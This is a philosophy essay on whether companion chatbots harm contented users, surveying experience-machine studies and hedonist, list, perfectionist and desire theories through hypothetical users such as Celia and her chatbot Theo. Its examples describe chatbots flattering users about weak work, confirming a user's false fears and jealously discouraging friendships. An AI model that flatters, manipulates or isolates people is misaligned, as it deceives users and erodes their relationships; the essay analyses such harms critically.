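Whatever they think of reality, people may refuse the machine because of status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, describes students who received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random. Only about 10% accepted a free swap, although roughly half would presumably have preferred the other gift.

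Felipe De Brigard tested this explanation by reversing Nozick's question. He asked students to imagine learning that their lives so far had taken place in a machine, and to choose between staying in it and leaving. Some students learned nothing about their real lives, while others learned that they were really prisoners in a maximum security prison or multimillionaire artists in Monaco. Only about half chose to leave when they knew nothing about the life outside, and the prospect of Monaco made no difference. If people valued reality above all, most should have left.

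De Brigard had only 24 students in each group and did not ask them Nozick's original question. Weijers asked it in a larger survey of first-year marketing and philosophy students, reported in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013). He also wrote a version designed to weaken the bias, in which students advised a stranger who had already spent half his life in a machine and had enjoyed that half more. In *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018), he asked American online workers a tidied-up version of the question, which was about what would be best for them, ignoring the effects on anyone else.

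| Researcher | Situation | Share choosing reality |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers, 2013 | Nozick's original machine | 84% |
| De Brigard | Already in a machine, real life not described | 54% |
| De Brigard | The same, but real life is "not at all like" the present one | 41% |
| De Brigard | Already in a machine, really an artist in Monaco | 50% |
| De Brigard | Already in a machine, really a prisoner | 13% |
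| Weijers, 2013 | Advising a stranger who has spent half his life in a machine | 45% |
| Weijers, 2018 | Tidied-up machine | 58% |
| Weijers, 2018 | The same, after family and friends have entered machines of their own | 32% |

These results weaken Nozick's argument considerably. Status quo bias probably isn't the whole explanation for why people refuse the machine, though De Brigard still concludes in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025) that it and an aversion to risk may explain the refusals. Support for reality fell by about 40 percentage points between Weijers's first version and the one about the stranger. He attributes 16 of those points to removing distracting details, 12 to asking about someone else, and only 12 to adding that the stranger was used to the machine. The prison result is also poor evidence of bias, because a hedonist would expect people to avoid prison anyway.

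Another explanation is that people do not want to lose the people they love. The share who would enter rose from 42% of 140 people to 68% of 101 when family and friends had already entered their own machines. *There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers, 2019) asks whether this attachment is a bias or a reasonable preference for keeping something valuable. The experiment cannot settle this, because anyone who stayed behind would be lonely. That would make reality less pleasant, so a hedonist would also expect more people to enter.

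This evidence makes Celia's mistake about the songs look less serious, because people seem to care less about reality as such than Nozick supposed. It is less reassuring about her lack of friends. The closest experiment to her case may be one by Hindriks and Douven, who replaced the machine with a pill that makes people feel wonderful without changing what they perceive. The share choosing pleasure rose from 29% with the machine to 53% with the pill. Theo is more like the pill, because Celia still perceives the world around her but takes more pleasure in her songs than they deserve.

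Status quo bias also matters less when we judge a stranger's completed life, as we do with Celia. But her two lives contain equal pleasure, which creates another problem. A reader who is 95% sure of hedonism would still pick the folk club, since real friendship involves no loss of pleasure and might have value of its own. Philosophers call this the freebie problem. It affects a survey by Rowland in which more than 90% of people preferred the real one of two equally pleasant lives, especially because he did not let them answer that the two were equally good.

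One remedy is to make friendship require giving up some pleasure. Suppose that Theo gives Celia 10.5 units of pleasure a day and the folk club gives her 10, so that choosing the club would leave her with 10,950 fewer units over sixty years. A reader who still thinks the club is better for her is accepting a loss of pleasure for the sake of friendship. A reader who now prefers Theo may have been a hedonist with a few doubts.

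### Do we expect her to suffer after all?

A hedonist may suspect that we still imagine Celia unhappy, even though she is content in the case as described. Weijers's paper on intuitive biases explains that intuitions come from fast, unconscious comparison with past experience, and that the mind fills in a sparsely described case from the most similar real one. For Celia, that may be a lonely person whose life went badly, so we might still expect her to break down at fifty.

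There is some evidence for this. Among the students who refused Nozick's experience machine, 34% gave reasons that ignored the rules of the case, such as the worry that the machine would break down. Training in philosophy does not seem to prevent such mistakes. Löhr found failures of imagination among 46% of the philosophers who preferred reality and 39% of the non-philosophers who did.

That leaves many people who apparently followed the rules. We can also reduce the problem by looking back on Celia's life after her death. Suppose her executor finds sixty years of cheerful diaries that we know are accurate. Her life is over, so we have nothing left to dread on her behalf. Many readers will probably feel less uneasy about her, but some will still think she missed something.

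In *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, Bramble (2016) gives hedonists a bolder reply by arguing that a life without love could not feel as good. He doubts that any family could fake affection for years without making the businessman's experience worse, even if the businessman never suspected anything. People who do not love you misread your moods and comfort you at the wrong moment. Bramble adds that we can be unaware of how we feel. You may notice a refrigerator's whine only when it stops, and then realize it had been spoiling your afternoon. A user like Celia might therefore say she was content while missing a great deal of pleasure.

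This is a good reason to distrust mood surveys of real users, but it does not answer the imagined case, because the figures for Celia include any feelings she does not notice. Bramble accepts that it would be best to enter a machine that really could supply the pleasures of love. He thinks our intuitions about such a machine are nearly worthless, because we have no clear idea how it could work.

Bramble also has a reason to prefer the folk club even if it brings no more pleasure. He rejects Bentham's sum and holds that a pleasure which only repeats an earlier one adds nothing in itself to how well a life goes. The thousandth identical cup of coffee is valuable only if it refreshes you for other things. If sixty years of Theo's praise feel much the same, most of it adds nothing in itself, while each friendship brings pleasures of its own that change as it deepens. So a hedonist can say that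 Celia was worse off in one respect despite the equal totals. On Bramble's account she was also better off in another, since she avoided some kinds of pain, such as grief for a close friend.

This view is hard to accept because Bramble treats pains in the same way as pleasures, so the hundredth identical migraine would not in itself make a life any worse. A critic can also restore the original problem by supposing that Celia's conversations with Theo are as varied as those between friends. Even if Bramble is right about variety, his account implies only that Celia's life is less good for lacking certain pleasures, not that it is bad.

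### A wrong that leaves her no worse off

Theo's makers may have wronged Celia without harming her, especially if they knew that flattery would keep her subscribing. A hedonist can say that in her case, as in Owen's, our disapproval of the deceiver affects how we judge the victim's life.

Gregory found this unconvincing as a defense against the businessman, but we can test it in Celia's case by removing the wrongdoer. Suppose Theo's flattery is an undetected accident of its training, and the company believes the praise is fair. Much of the indignation about the songs then goes away. Plenty of people overrate their own songs without any help, and we tend to find them a little comic rather than badly off. So the hedonist's explanation works quite well for the flattery.

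Making the company innocent works less well for the missing friends. Celia could spend her evenings with Theo instead of at the folk club without anyone having wronged her, and she would still have no one to sing with. A reader who pitied her for that will probably still pity her.

Other moral concerns may still affect the comparison. De Lazari-Radek and Singer think people prefer the undeceived life partly because it does more for the world. Some of Löhr's philosophers refused the machine because of a husband, a son or a girlfriend. Celia has no dependents, and we can suppose that the two people at the folk club found other friends just as good. If her life still seems poorer, concern for other people is unlikely to be the reason.

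### Can something harm her without changing her experience?

Some hedonists rely on a general principle, the experience requirement. As Bramble states it, something can benefit or harm a being only if it affects what the being's experiences are like. His argument for it has two premises.

1. If something could harm a person without affecting her experiences, it could do so after her death.
2. Nothing can harm or benefit a person after her death.

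It follows that nothing can harm or benefit a person without affecting her experiences. To support the second premise, Bramble considers Vincent van Gogh and Emily Dickinson, who longed for recognition but became famous only after they died. If events after death could benefit them, their enormous success should have made their lives fairly fortunate, but their lives still seem sad. He supports the first premise by asking why being alive should matter if experience doesn't. He answers that death puts a person beyond harm because it ends her experiences.

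Bramble admits that the argument is not decisive, because fame after death might benefit people very slightly. Someone who thinks that breaking a deathbed promise harms the dead person will also reject the second premise.

Even if the requirement is true, it does not show that Theo did Celia no harm. It rules out harm only when experience stays the same, as the businessman's does. Celia's evenings with Theo felt very different from evenings at the folk club, although the total pleasure was the same. To conclude that she was not harmed, the hedonist must also claim that changes in experience matter only through pleasure and pain. Bramble says he takes this for granted, but it is what the critic disputes in Celia's case.

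A critic could therefore accept the experience requirement and still reject hedonism. She might think that some experiences, such as coming to understand a difficult friend or hearing a song finally come right, are worth having for more than their pleasantness. Celia had fewer such experiences. Most objective list theorists go further and care whether the friendship was real, not only how it felt. To separate the two kinds of critic, suppose Celia could also have joined a folk club whose members pretended to like her so skilfully that being in it felt exactly like having real friends.

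| View | Real friends or perfect pretenders? | Real friends or Theo? |
|---|---|---|
| Experience requirement alone | Equally good for her | Does not settle it |
| Hedonism | Equally good for her | Equally good for her |
| Some experiences matter beyond their pleasantness | Equally good for her | Real friends are better |
| Real friendship is good in itself | Real friends are better | Real friends are better |

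Only the critic in the bottom row has to answer Bramble's argument. Bramble tests that critic's view by imagining a Same-Experiences Machine, which would give you precisely the experiences you would have had outside it. He thinks entering it would make no difference to your well-being, though he expects some readers to disagree. His hedonism gives him no similar argument against the critic in the row above.

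### Higher pleasures

Some philosophers who feel that Celia missed something would still rather repair hedonism than abandon it. One way is to rank pleasures by quality, as Mill did. His view is most attractive for extreme cases such as Roger Crisp's oyster, which enjoys something like floating very drunk in a warm bath for so long that its total pleasure exceeds any human being's. Celia's life is less extreme, because she loves music and even a dull song takes some thought to write. But friendship and well-made songs would probably have given her more of the higher pleasures.

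In *Hedonism*, Gregory points out that a hedonist such as Mill can define the quality of a pleasure by what it feels like or by what it is about. Only the first definition lets Mill keep the principle that lives which feel the same are equally good. Under the second, delight in a friend counts for more than delight in a chatbot, even if the two feel the same.

Either way, a hedonist also has to decide how to weigh displeasure. In *An Introduction to Ill-Being*, Kagan observes that ill-being raises overlooked problems for qualitative hedonism. Celia's case shows how one can arise. Suppose that higher pleasures count double. They make up 5 of the 13 units of pleasure at the folk club and 3 of the 11 with Theo, so the weighted totals for pleasure are 18 and 14. But the displeasures at the folk club, such as grief for a friend and shame at a weak song, seem to involve the same higher capacities,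 while Celia's one unit of displeasure with Theo comes from ordinary aches and colds.

| How much the higher displeasures count | Folk club | Theo |
|---|---|---|
| The same as other displeasures | 18 − 3 = 15 | 14 − 1 = 13 |
| Double | 18 − 6 = 12 | 14 − 1 = 13 |
| Half | 18 − 1.5 = 16.5 | 14 − 1 = 13 |

If higher displeasures count double, as higher pleasures do, Theo is better for her, the opposite of what the repair was meant to achieve. To avoid this result, a hedonist would have to explain why quality matters less for displeasure, or why grief is less bad for a person than an equally unpleasant toothache. Gregory also finds it unclear whether people who rank pleasures by quality would want to rank pains that way.

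However Mill resolves this, he can show only that Celia's life was less good than it might have been. A lower pleasure is still a pleasure, so it adds something to her life, and more of it could never make her life bad.

### Pleasures that rest on a mistake

Fred Feldman suggested adjusting a pleasure's value according to whether it is taken in something true, which would discount Celia's delight in her songs as well as Owen's in his stories. Suppose that 4 of Celia's 11 daily units come from her belief that her songs are excellent, and that false pleasures count for half. Her balance falls from 10 to 8 units a day. Theo then leaves her 43,800 units worse off over her life than the folk club would have, since her pleasures there would have been true.

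Truth-adjusted hedonism explains what is wrong with the flattery, but it again implies only that Celia's life is less good. Even if false pleasures counted for nothing, she would still have 7 units of pleasure and 1 of displeasure each day. The theory also leaves out what many people will find most troubling about her life, which is that Theo can take the place of friends. Celia knows that Theo is software, so her pleasure in its company involves no mistake and counts in full. If Theo had kept her company honestly for sixty years and she had made no friends, the theory would give no reason to discount her pleasure. Someone who agrees with Helton that a chatbot can thwart a person's capacity for friendship will think that the theory misidentifies the problem.

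Mathison (2018), in *Asymmetries and Ill-Being*, raises the further difficulty of how to set the discount. A runner who thinks she came nineteenth when she came twentieth should surely lose less than the deceived businessman, but it is hard to say how much less, or whether she should lose less for a reasonable mistake than for a foolish one.

The other difficulty is false pain. Feldman admitted he had no clear intuition about whether a pain is better, worse or just as bad when it rests on a mistake. Mathison thinks it is just as bad. Romeo grieves because he believes Juliet is dead, and the fact that she is only asleep does not make his suffering any milder. The same is true of a user who is terrified because a chatbot has wrongly confirmed that the police are watching him. If his fear counted for less because it was mistaken, the falsehood would count partly in the chatbot's favor. So a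 hedonist should probably adjust the value of pleasures for truth but leave pains alone. The adjustment can then explain how a false belief makes a life less good, but not how it makes a life bad.

### Authentic happiness

L. W. Sumner's theory covers whether people are satisfied with their lives as well as how they feel, so it is not strictly a form of hedonism. On his view, a person is well off if she is happy with her life and her happiness is informed and autonomous. Whether a false belief lowers her well-being depends on how she would react to the truth. Celia's false belief about her songs does not lower her well-being if she would shrug on learning that they were dull, but if she would be devastated, her well-being is lower than she thinks, even if she never finds out.

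Mathison takes this to mean that we should rate Celia's well-being as she would have rated it if informed. Suppose that she rates her life at +8 but would have rated it at −4 had she known about the songs. Then her life was bad for her, although she enjoyed nearly all of it. None of the other repairs could produce that result. But Sumner probably should not accept it, because he also says that a life goes badly when the person authentically experiences it as unsatisfying, and Celia never did.

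The full adjustment has another odd consequence. Mathison imagines the businessman telling his story to a bartender, who replies that he is no worse off now than before he found out. Sumner's theory implies that the bartender is right, because the man's well-being had already fallen. Mathison suggests moving only halfway toward the informed rating, which would put Celia at +2. Her life would then still be good, but much less good than she thought.

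Mathison's main objection is that the information condition fails for unhappiness. He imagines Frank, who is deeply depressed because he thinks Jim does not love him. Jim does love him, and Frank would be overjoyed to know it. If we adjust Frank's well-being in the same way as Celia's, he counts as doing well while he lies in bed in despair. Mathison concludes that misinformed misery should count in full. Sumner would then need to explain why information matters when people are happy but not when they are miserable, since he introduced the condition to make sure people were judging their actual lives.

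The autonomy condition raises a different problem. Sumner worried about people who are content because hardship or indoctrination has lowered their standards. Theo was with Celia from the time she was 25, telling her what a good song was and how a friend behaves, so perhaps her standards were no longer her own. In that case, according to Mathison, Sumner's theory assigns her no level of well-being, because it relies on her own judgment and she has none that counts. The same would be true of a miserable man whose cult had taught him that life is nasty and short. Sumner himself says a complete theory must apply in every situation, but with his we could not say that the man was badly off or that Celia's sixty years were worth living.

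## Whether the user loses a good or suffers a positive bad

Many readers will still think that Celia would have been better off at the folk club, and the repaired versions of hedonism do not fully explain why. These readers may give up hedonism and hold that friendship is good for people regardless of how much pleasure it brings. On that view, Celia missed something good by spending her evenings with Theo. But it does not follow that anything in her life was bad for her, and we cannot determine whether anything was just by knowing which things are good for people.

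Hedonists know what to count as bad, because displeasure is the obvious opposite of pleasure. The opposite of friendship is less obvious. It might be having no friends, having an enemy, or having a friend who is bad for you. Kagan raises the same puzzle about knowledge in *An Introduction to Ill-Being*.

A lost good is the absence of something that would have made a life better, whereas a positive bad makes a life worse in itself. Mathison imagines setting out to buy an ice cream and getting such terrible back pain that he never reaches the stand. He loses the pleasure of the ice cream, but the pain is plainly also bad in itself.

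### From 10 to 6, and below zero

Suppose an objective list theorist scores whole lives by adding up the goods in them and subtracting the bads. The scores here are invented and aren't units of pleasure. Celia's life at the folk club scores 10, including 4 for friendship. Her life with Theo, a chatbot, lacks those 4 points, so it scores 6. If her bond with Theo is also a positive bad, worth −8, the total falls to −2.

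| Celia's life | Friendship | Other goods | Positive bads | Total | Harm compared with the folk club |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the folk club | 4 | 6 | 0 | 10 | – |
| With Theo, if she only loses a good | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| With Theo, if the bond is also a positive bad | 0 | 6 | −8 | −2 | 12 |
| With no goods or bads at all | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The bottom row shows how far lost goods can lower a person's well-being. Kelley, in *Subjective Theories of Ill-Being*, argues that someone who merely lacks goods is at worst at a neutral level, so only a positive bad can bring her below it. *Less than Zero?* (2022) grants that one could formally explain ill-being without positive bads. A theorist could, for instance, decide that a life needs at least 3 points of goods to be worth living. But the paper holds that some experiences are positive bads anyway, and the pain of kidney stones is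 probably one of them.

The comparative account counts both the lost good and the positive bad as harms, because Celia's life would have scored higher without Theo in either case. But it does not distinguish between them. If she had kept her friends but suffered a positive bad worth −4, her life would still have scored 6 and the harm would still have been 4.

The difference matters more for Joan, the widow who cannot manage her stairs. If she weren't talking to the chatbot Bea in the evenings, she would be watching television. Neither gives her friendship, so Bea has not deprived her of it. A critic who thinks Bea is worse for her than an equally pleasant television program must therefore find a positive bad in her relationship with Bea.

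### How to recognize a positive bad

In *The Value and Significance of Ill-Being*, Woodard shows why we can't define a positive bad as anything that makes a life worse than it would have been without it. Ash loves chocolate, but one day his sense of taste stops working and chocolate gives him no pleasure. The absence of his usual pleasure makes his life worse than it would otherwise have been, but he has only missed a treat, and nothing bad is present.

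Woodard solves this by comparing each feature of a life with a neutral one, which makes no difference in itself to how the life goes. A feature is bad if the life would have been better with something neutral in its place. By this test, pain is bad but Ash's tasteless chocolate is not. To test Celia's bond with Theo, we would imagine her life with something neutral in its place, such as the color of her front door. Her pleasures would stay the same and she would still have no friends. If her life then seems better, the bond was a positive bad, whereas if it seems just as good, she only lacked friends.

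Woodard admits that the test cannot handle a good whose absence always brings something bad. Tranquillity may be such a good, because a person who lacks it may necessarily be disturbed. If friendship is one too, so that isolation is a positive bad, Joan would also suffer that bad while watching television, and it would still give her no reason to switch Bea off.

A positive bad also need not make a life bad overall. In another of Woodard's examples, Laila breaks her arm on a Tuesday. The pain is bad for her, but even that day may go well for her overall if it contains enough pleasure.

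### Rice on false beliefs, bad relationships and failure

Rice, an objective list theorist, denies that failed projects, false beliefs or unhealthy relationships are bad in themselves. He thinks they can have bad effects, contain bad elements such as pain, or prevent a person from getting something good, but are not bad in any further way.

He argues for this partly by comparing cases with and without the supposed bad. The same kind of comparison can be made using examples of chatbot use. In each row below, both people have the same pleasures and displeasures, and the difference between them has no other effects.

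| Supposed bad | Someone who has it | Someone who does not | What both of them lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Owen thinks his weak stories are excellent | Owen has no idea how good they are | Knowledge of how good they are |
| Unhealthy relationship | A woman has a selfish friend who never upsets her | The woman has no such friend | A good friendship |
| Failed project | Celia tries for years to write a fine song and never does | Celia spends those years happily singing other people's songs | A fine song of her own |

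If the two people in a row seem equally well off, the supposed bad is no worse than the loss of the good. This is most plausible for the selfish friend. Selfish friends usually hurt people, and without the hurt it is hard to say why having one would be worse than having no friend.

Rice also considers whether these supposed bads could make a life worse than no life at all. We can easily imagine enough pain doing this. It is much harder to imagine false beliefs alone doing it to a cheerful person's life, however many we add. Rice notes that even David Benatar, a philosopher known for his bleak view of human life, does not list false belief among the basic bads.

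His remaining argument is about the role of mistakes and failures in pursuing good things. A scientist may work through a dozen wrong theories before finding the right one. If each wrong theory were bad for her in itself, a cautious colleague who never guessed would have an advantage over her that he does not seem to deserve.

The comparison in Owen's row is the least secure. If Owen had no opinion of his work, he might ask somebody about it, but he thinks he understands it and has stopped asking. Rice can explain this as a false belief preventing a good. Kauppinen could call Owen's false sense of understanding a positive bad, because taking every story to a chatbot that has never responded negatively to one is poor inquiry. But that verdict depends on Kauppinen's perfectionism, and the comparison alone does not seem strong enough to establish it.

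If Rice is right, flattery harms Owen by keeping him from knowledge and from better stories. The harm may be large, but his life stays above zero unless he also suffers. On this view, Celia's life scores 6 rather than −2. If even an unhealthy relationship with a person is not bad in itself, it is hard to see why Joan's comfortable relationship with a chatbot would be bad in itself.

A list theorist could follow Rice and still count pain as bad in itself. If pain were the only thing she counted as bad in itself, she would agree with hedonists about ill-being but not about well-being.

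### Capacities that produce the wrong result

Traditional perfectionists have trouble explaining how anything can be bad in itself. They hold that exercising our central capacities is good for us, but the least anyone can exercise a capacity is not at all, which has zero value, not negative value. In *Failure*, Gwen Bradford proposes a remedy she calls tripartite perfectionism.

Bradford starts from the idea that a capacity is a capacity to do something. Theoretical reason is for gaining knowledge or understanding, and practical reason is for attaining our ends. Exercising either capacity is worth something in itself, but the exercise can turn out in three ways. She calls the bad one "malfilled".

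| | Fulfilled | Unfulfilled | Malfilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical reason | Knowledge | No conclusion | A false belief |
| Practical reason | Attaining an end | Neither attaining the end nor getting what one aimed to avoid | Getting what one aimed to avoid |
| Value of the result | Good | A lost good | A positive bad |

The middle column shows why failing takes more than not achieving an end. Bradford points out that people often aim at one thing rather than another. In her marathon example, Georgia wants to run at least as fast as last year rather than slower. She succeeds if she beats her old time, even in 564th place, and fails if she is slower. But if the race is cancelled because of a tornado, she neither succeeds nor fails.

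Bradford explains pain in the same way. Nearly everyone has a standing aim to feel good rather than bad, so a person in pain is feeling what she aims to avoid. On this account, pain, failure and false belief are all bad for the same reason. An objective list theorist would have to add them to the list separately, without explaining what they have in common.

A failure can still be worth having overall. Bradford tells a partly fictional story in which Alexander Graham Bell tries to make a hearing aid for his wife and mother but produces the telephone instead. His failure is bad in one respect, but the result and his skilled effort are both good.

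On this theory, contented users can suffer positive bads. Owen aims to write good endings but writes weak ones. Nora, who wrongly believes that her sister took their mother's money, has a malfilled capacity for theoretical reason. This would be true even if she had reasoned perfectly, because Bradford holds that a false belief is bad in itself even when the evidence supports it. If a chatbot misleads a careful user with a biased selection of facts, that user is therefore worse off than one who reaches no conclusion.

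Joan is different, because she wants a pleasant evening rather than a lonely one, and she gets it. A critic could add that she also has a capacity for friendship, and that it has produced attachment to something that cannot be a friend. This might improve Helton's argument that chatbots thwart that capacity. Helton compared the user to a pedestrian whose path is repeatedly blocked, but that pedestrian may be more like a runner whose race is canceled. On Bradford's scheme, a capacity that is merely stopped is unfulfilled, so to find a positive bad, Helton would have to claim that Joan's capacity was exercised and produced the wrong result. She would then need to explain why attachment to Bea is the wrong result when Joan knows what Bea is and wanted the comfort.

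### Why does pain hurt infants?

In *A Painful End for Perfectionism?*, Fletcher objects that Bradford's theory cannot explain why all bad pains are bad, though he agrees that it improves on earlier attempts. A simple perfectionist might say that pleasure is good because it exercises our senses, but a toothache exercises them as much as a massage does. Richard Kraut suggested that pain is bad because it involves disorder in the senses. That may be true of pain in a missing leg, but pain in an injured leg can be just as intense and just as bad when the nerves work perfectly.

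Bradford avoids these problems because her explanation depends on the person having an aim, not on the senses. But newborn babies feel pain, and it is bad for them, even though they almost certainly have no general aim of feeling good. To have that aim, they would need to be able to think about feeling good, and the parts of the brain that handle planning are barely developed at birth.

Fletcher considers what a perfectionist could say in reply.

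- Perhaps infant pain is not bad for infants, and evolution has disposed us to think it is because that belief makes us protect them. Fletcher finds this very hard to accept, though he admits that he cannot refute it without begging the question.
- Perhaps infants have a simple desire to feel good. But an unfulfilled desire is not a failure of any capacity. Fletcher wants Tottenham Hotspur to win the league every season, and their failure to do so does not make him bad at wanting things.
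- Perhaps a different theory applies to infants, on which pain is bad because of how it feels. Then the perfectionist must explain why the same feeling stops mattering once a child is old enough to have aims.

As Fletcher reports, Bradford concedes that perfectionists must give up the natural thought that pain is bad because it hurts. *Less than Zero?* also rejects the appeal to a standing aim of avoiding bad experiences.

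Kauppinen's version of perfectionism counts the capacity for good and bad feelings among those that make us who we are. A perfectionist could therefore say that pain is a failure by the standards of that capacity, which infants also have. But if pain is a failure simply because it feels bad, this explanation is very close to the hedonist's.

Fletcher's objection seems to refute the claim that pain is bad only because it defeats an aim. It applies to chatbots as well as to babies, since a person with advanced dementia may have no general aims left and still be frightened by a chatbot's unfamiliar voice. But the objection does not undermine Bradford's account of false belief and failure. One could accept that account and add that pain is bad because of how it feels, which would make the theory less unified but more believable. Owen's weak endings would then be bad for him for the reason Bradford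 gives, while a lonely evening would be bad for him because of how it feels.

### Not getting what you want, or getting what you hate

Desire theorists must also choose what to count as bad. Kelley compares two options in *What Should the Desire Theorist Say About Ill-Being?* On the frustration view, it is bad for a person to want something and not get it. On the aversion view, it is bad for a person to be averse to something that is the case. On both views, getting what one wants is good.

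Kelley's example is Jason, who has longed all his life to be an architect. He has paid for expert training and neglected his other talents, but has reluctantly come to see that he lacks the ability. His life seems to contain something tragic, and the frustration view explains what it is.

Kagan doubts that the frustration of a desire can be a positive bad. If Jason had never wanted to be an architect, he would also have missed the benefit of becoming one, and nobody would call that a positive bad. Kelley answers that wanting something makes it matter to you whether it happens. But he rejects the frustration view for another reason. Many people accept desire theory because they think that nothing can be good for a person who is completely indifferent to it. Kelley thinks they should also accept that nothing is bad for a person unless they have a negative attitude toward it. Wanting something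 is a positive attitude, so on the frustration view something could be bad for a person who has no negative attitude toward it.

Heathwood reaches the aversion view more tentatively and wonders whether Kelley's principle begs the question. He argues that a theory that counts satisfied desires as good should count satisfied aversions as bad, because aversion is the opposite of desire. He also considers the view that frustrated desires and satisfied aversions are both bad, and the view that they are the same thing. If they are the same, wanting sunshine just is being averse to its absence, and there is no choice to make between frustration and aversion. Mathison also thinks desire theorists should replace frustration with aversion.

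Heathwood discusses Sumner's example of someone who enjoys a decent red wine while wishing for a finer one. Sumner thinks this person has only missed a good. Heathwood replies, as he did about the person who wants sunshine on a cloudy day, that the unfulfilled wish may be a positive bad. Joan similarly enjoys Bea but would rather have a human friend. Whoever is right, her wish for a human friend would go unfulfilled even without Bea.

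On these views, we need to know more than how a contented user feels to tell whether she has suffered anything. A person can be averse to something without knowing that it has happened. For example, a man may hate the idea of boring his guests and not realize that he is boring them.

| User | A frustrated desire? | An aversion to something that is the case? |
|---|---|---|
| Owen, who wants to write good stories | Yes | Only if he would hate to be writing weak ones |
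| Joan, who would like a human friend | Yes, but she would have it without Bea | Perhaps to being alone, but not to talking to Bea |
| Celia, who does not miss having friends | No | No |

If Owen merely hopes that his stories are good, he suffers a positive bad on the frustration view but only loses a good on the aversion view. The choice between the views makes no difference to Celia's friendlessness. If only her actual desires count, she doesn't even lose a good by lacking friends, though she might if we count what she would have wanted with more experience of them.

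Martin's case raises the same problem for the aversion view as for desire theory. If ten years of flattery stop him from minding that he treats his brother unfairly, the aversion view implies that his unfairness is no longer bad for him.

### A good without an opposite

Some goods may have no bad counterpart. Mathison argues that autonomy, or running one's own life, is one of them. On his view, someone with no autonomy lacks a good, but the lack is neutral rather than bad. He thinks that some counterparts of knowledge, however, are bad in themselves, and that achievement also has a bad opposite.

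This would limit what a critic can say about dependence and manipulation. If Theo shaped Celia's standards so thoroughly that they were no longer her own, she lost whatever autonomy would have added to her life, but that loss could not take her below zero. Manipulation may seem worse than a mere lack of autonomy, since we do not pity babies, who also lack it. But we may be able to explain this without a positive bad, because babies are not missing anything they could have had, and a manipulator also treats someone badly.

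Mathison's view handles the miserable cult member better than Sumner's theory, which could not assign him any level of well-being. On Mathison's view, the man lacks the good of autonomy, and his misery counts fully against his well-being.

### Whether bads weigh more than goods

So far a unit of something bad has canceled a unit of something good. Mathison argues that pain is in fact worse than an equally intense pleasure is good. Celia's case shows how much can depend on this. Her two lives had equal hedonic balances, but if each unit of displeasure counts one and a half times, the daily sums become:

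*folk club: 13 − (1.5 × 3) = 8.5*

*Theo: 11 − (1.5 × 1) = 9.5*

Theo is now better for Celia. Companion AI tends to spare people the friction of human company, so giving more weight to displeasure will usually count in its favor. Raising Celia's pleasure at the folk club to 14 would make the balances equal again and keep her case a fair test.

Woodard asks whether we could ever establish such a weighting. He describes a man called Smith who might go from 10 units of pain to 1, or from 1 unit of pleasure to 10. The changes are the same size, but many people would say the first improves his life more. Jamie Mayerfeld, whom Woodard quotes, thinks that supplying a drug that gave people intense joy would matter less than supplying anesthetics that spared them equally intense pain. But the anesthetics may matter more because we have a stronger duty to relieve suffering, not because relief is worth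 more to the person.

To test the weighting directly, we would have to match a pleasure with a pain of equal intensity and length, add both to a life, and ask whether the life had got better or worse. Woodard tries this with half an hour in a warm bath and half an hour of being cold. He cannot reach a confident answer, and suspects that his sense of how much pleasure the bath gives already includes a judgment of how good it is for him. Some psychologists believe people can match the intensity of different sensations, such as the loudness of a sound and the sweetness of a taste, which might help in comparing pleasure with pain. Nobody has a comparable method for deciding how much false belief equals a given amount of knowledge. The −8 in Celia's table is therefore only an illustration, and a critic who claims that a chatbot could make a cheerful life worse than nothing has no established way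 to support a figure of that size.

### A working list of harms from companion AI

People who design or regulate chatbots have to identify harms before philosophers settle these questions. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, by Knox, Katie Bradford (who works in communication studies) and colleagues (2025), lists harms for practical use. It links traits of AI companions, such as the lack of a natural end to the relationship, to their possible causes and possible harms, and presents these links as hypotheses for researchers to test.

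Their definition of harm is comparative. A companion harms people who are worse off overall than they would have been either without it or with a more responsibly designed one. In their example, a companion that jealously discourages its user from seeing other people could leave him isolated when a better one would not have. The definition follows Northcott's advice to name the contrast. It also means a companion can harm someone whose life it has improved, if a better design would have improved it more.

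The list itself contains several kinds of thing.

| Harm on the list | What kind of harm it is |
|---|---|
| Reduced emotional well-being | A positive bad or a lost good, since it covers both more suffering and less happiness |
| Reduced autonomy, reduced connection with the physical world, poorer human relationships, reduced social belonging | Lost goods, as worded |
| Deception | Possibly a positive bad |
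| Death | Usually explained as the loss of further good life |
| Injustice, unequal distribution of well-being | Moral concerns that need not make any particular person worse off |
| Reduced resources, less influence from other humans | Bad because of their effects |

A plural list covers both a user who feels fine while his friendships weaken and a user in distress, whereas measuring only mood or only friendships would miss one of them. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who worried about what would happen to the chatbot when they could no longer talk to it, and who had stopped talking to it for about a day after the thought occurred to them. This worry was clearly unpleasant, whatever one's theory of friendship. Hedonists, list theorists and desire theorists can all use the list, because each can treat the items they do not think bad in themselves as warning signs of something that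 is.

But we cannot determine from the list whether a person is worse off overall, which the definition requires. If an AI companion makes a man less lonely but also makes his friendships shallower, he gains under one heading and loses under another, and Knox and colleagues give no weights for comparing them. A hedonist would ask how much pleasure he loses through the shallower friendships. A list theorist would also count the friendships themselves, and might reach the opposite verdict.

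The entry for deception has a similar gap. Knox and colleagues define deception as willful misrepresentation, so the entry would not cover flattery that a chatbot acquired by accident, even though such flattery would leave Celia just as wrong about her songs. The entry may therefore describe a wrong to the user rather than a harm.

They also do not count a failure to benefit as harm, because the alternative might have involved the same failure. That is reasonable when the alternative is no companion. It is harder to reconcile with the comparison to a better design, because a user who misses a benefit is worse off than he would have been with a better companion that provided it.

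Knox and colleagues take no position on which of their harms are bad in themselves, and do not think this affects their analysis. For many design decisions, they are right. If a companion that acts jealous drives away a user's friends, its makers should change it whether he has lost a good or suffered a positive bad. But Joan had no evening company to lose, and talking to Bea makes her feel better. Her relationships are no worse than if she had watched television. If something about those evenings is still bad for her, it will not appear on a list of reductions.
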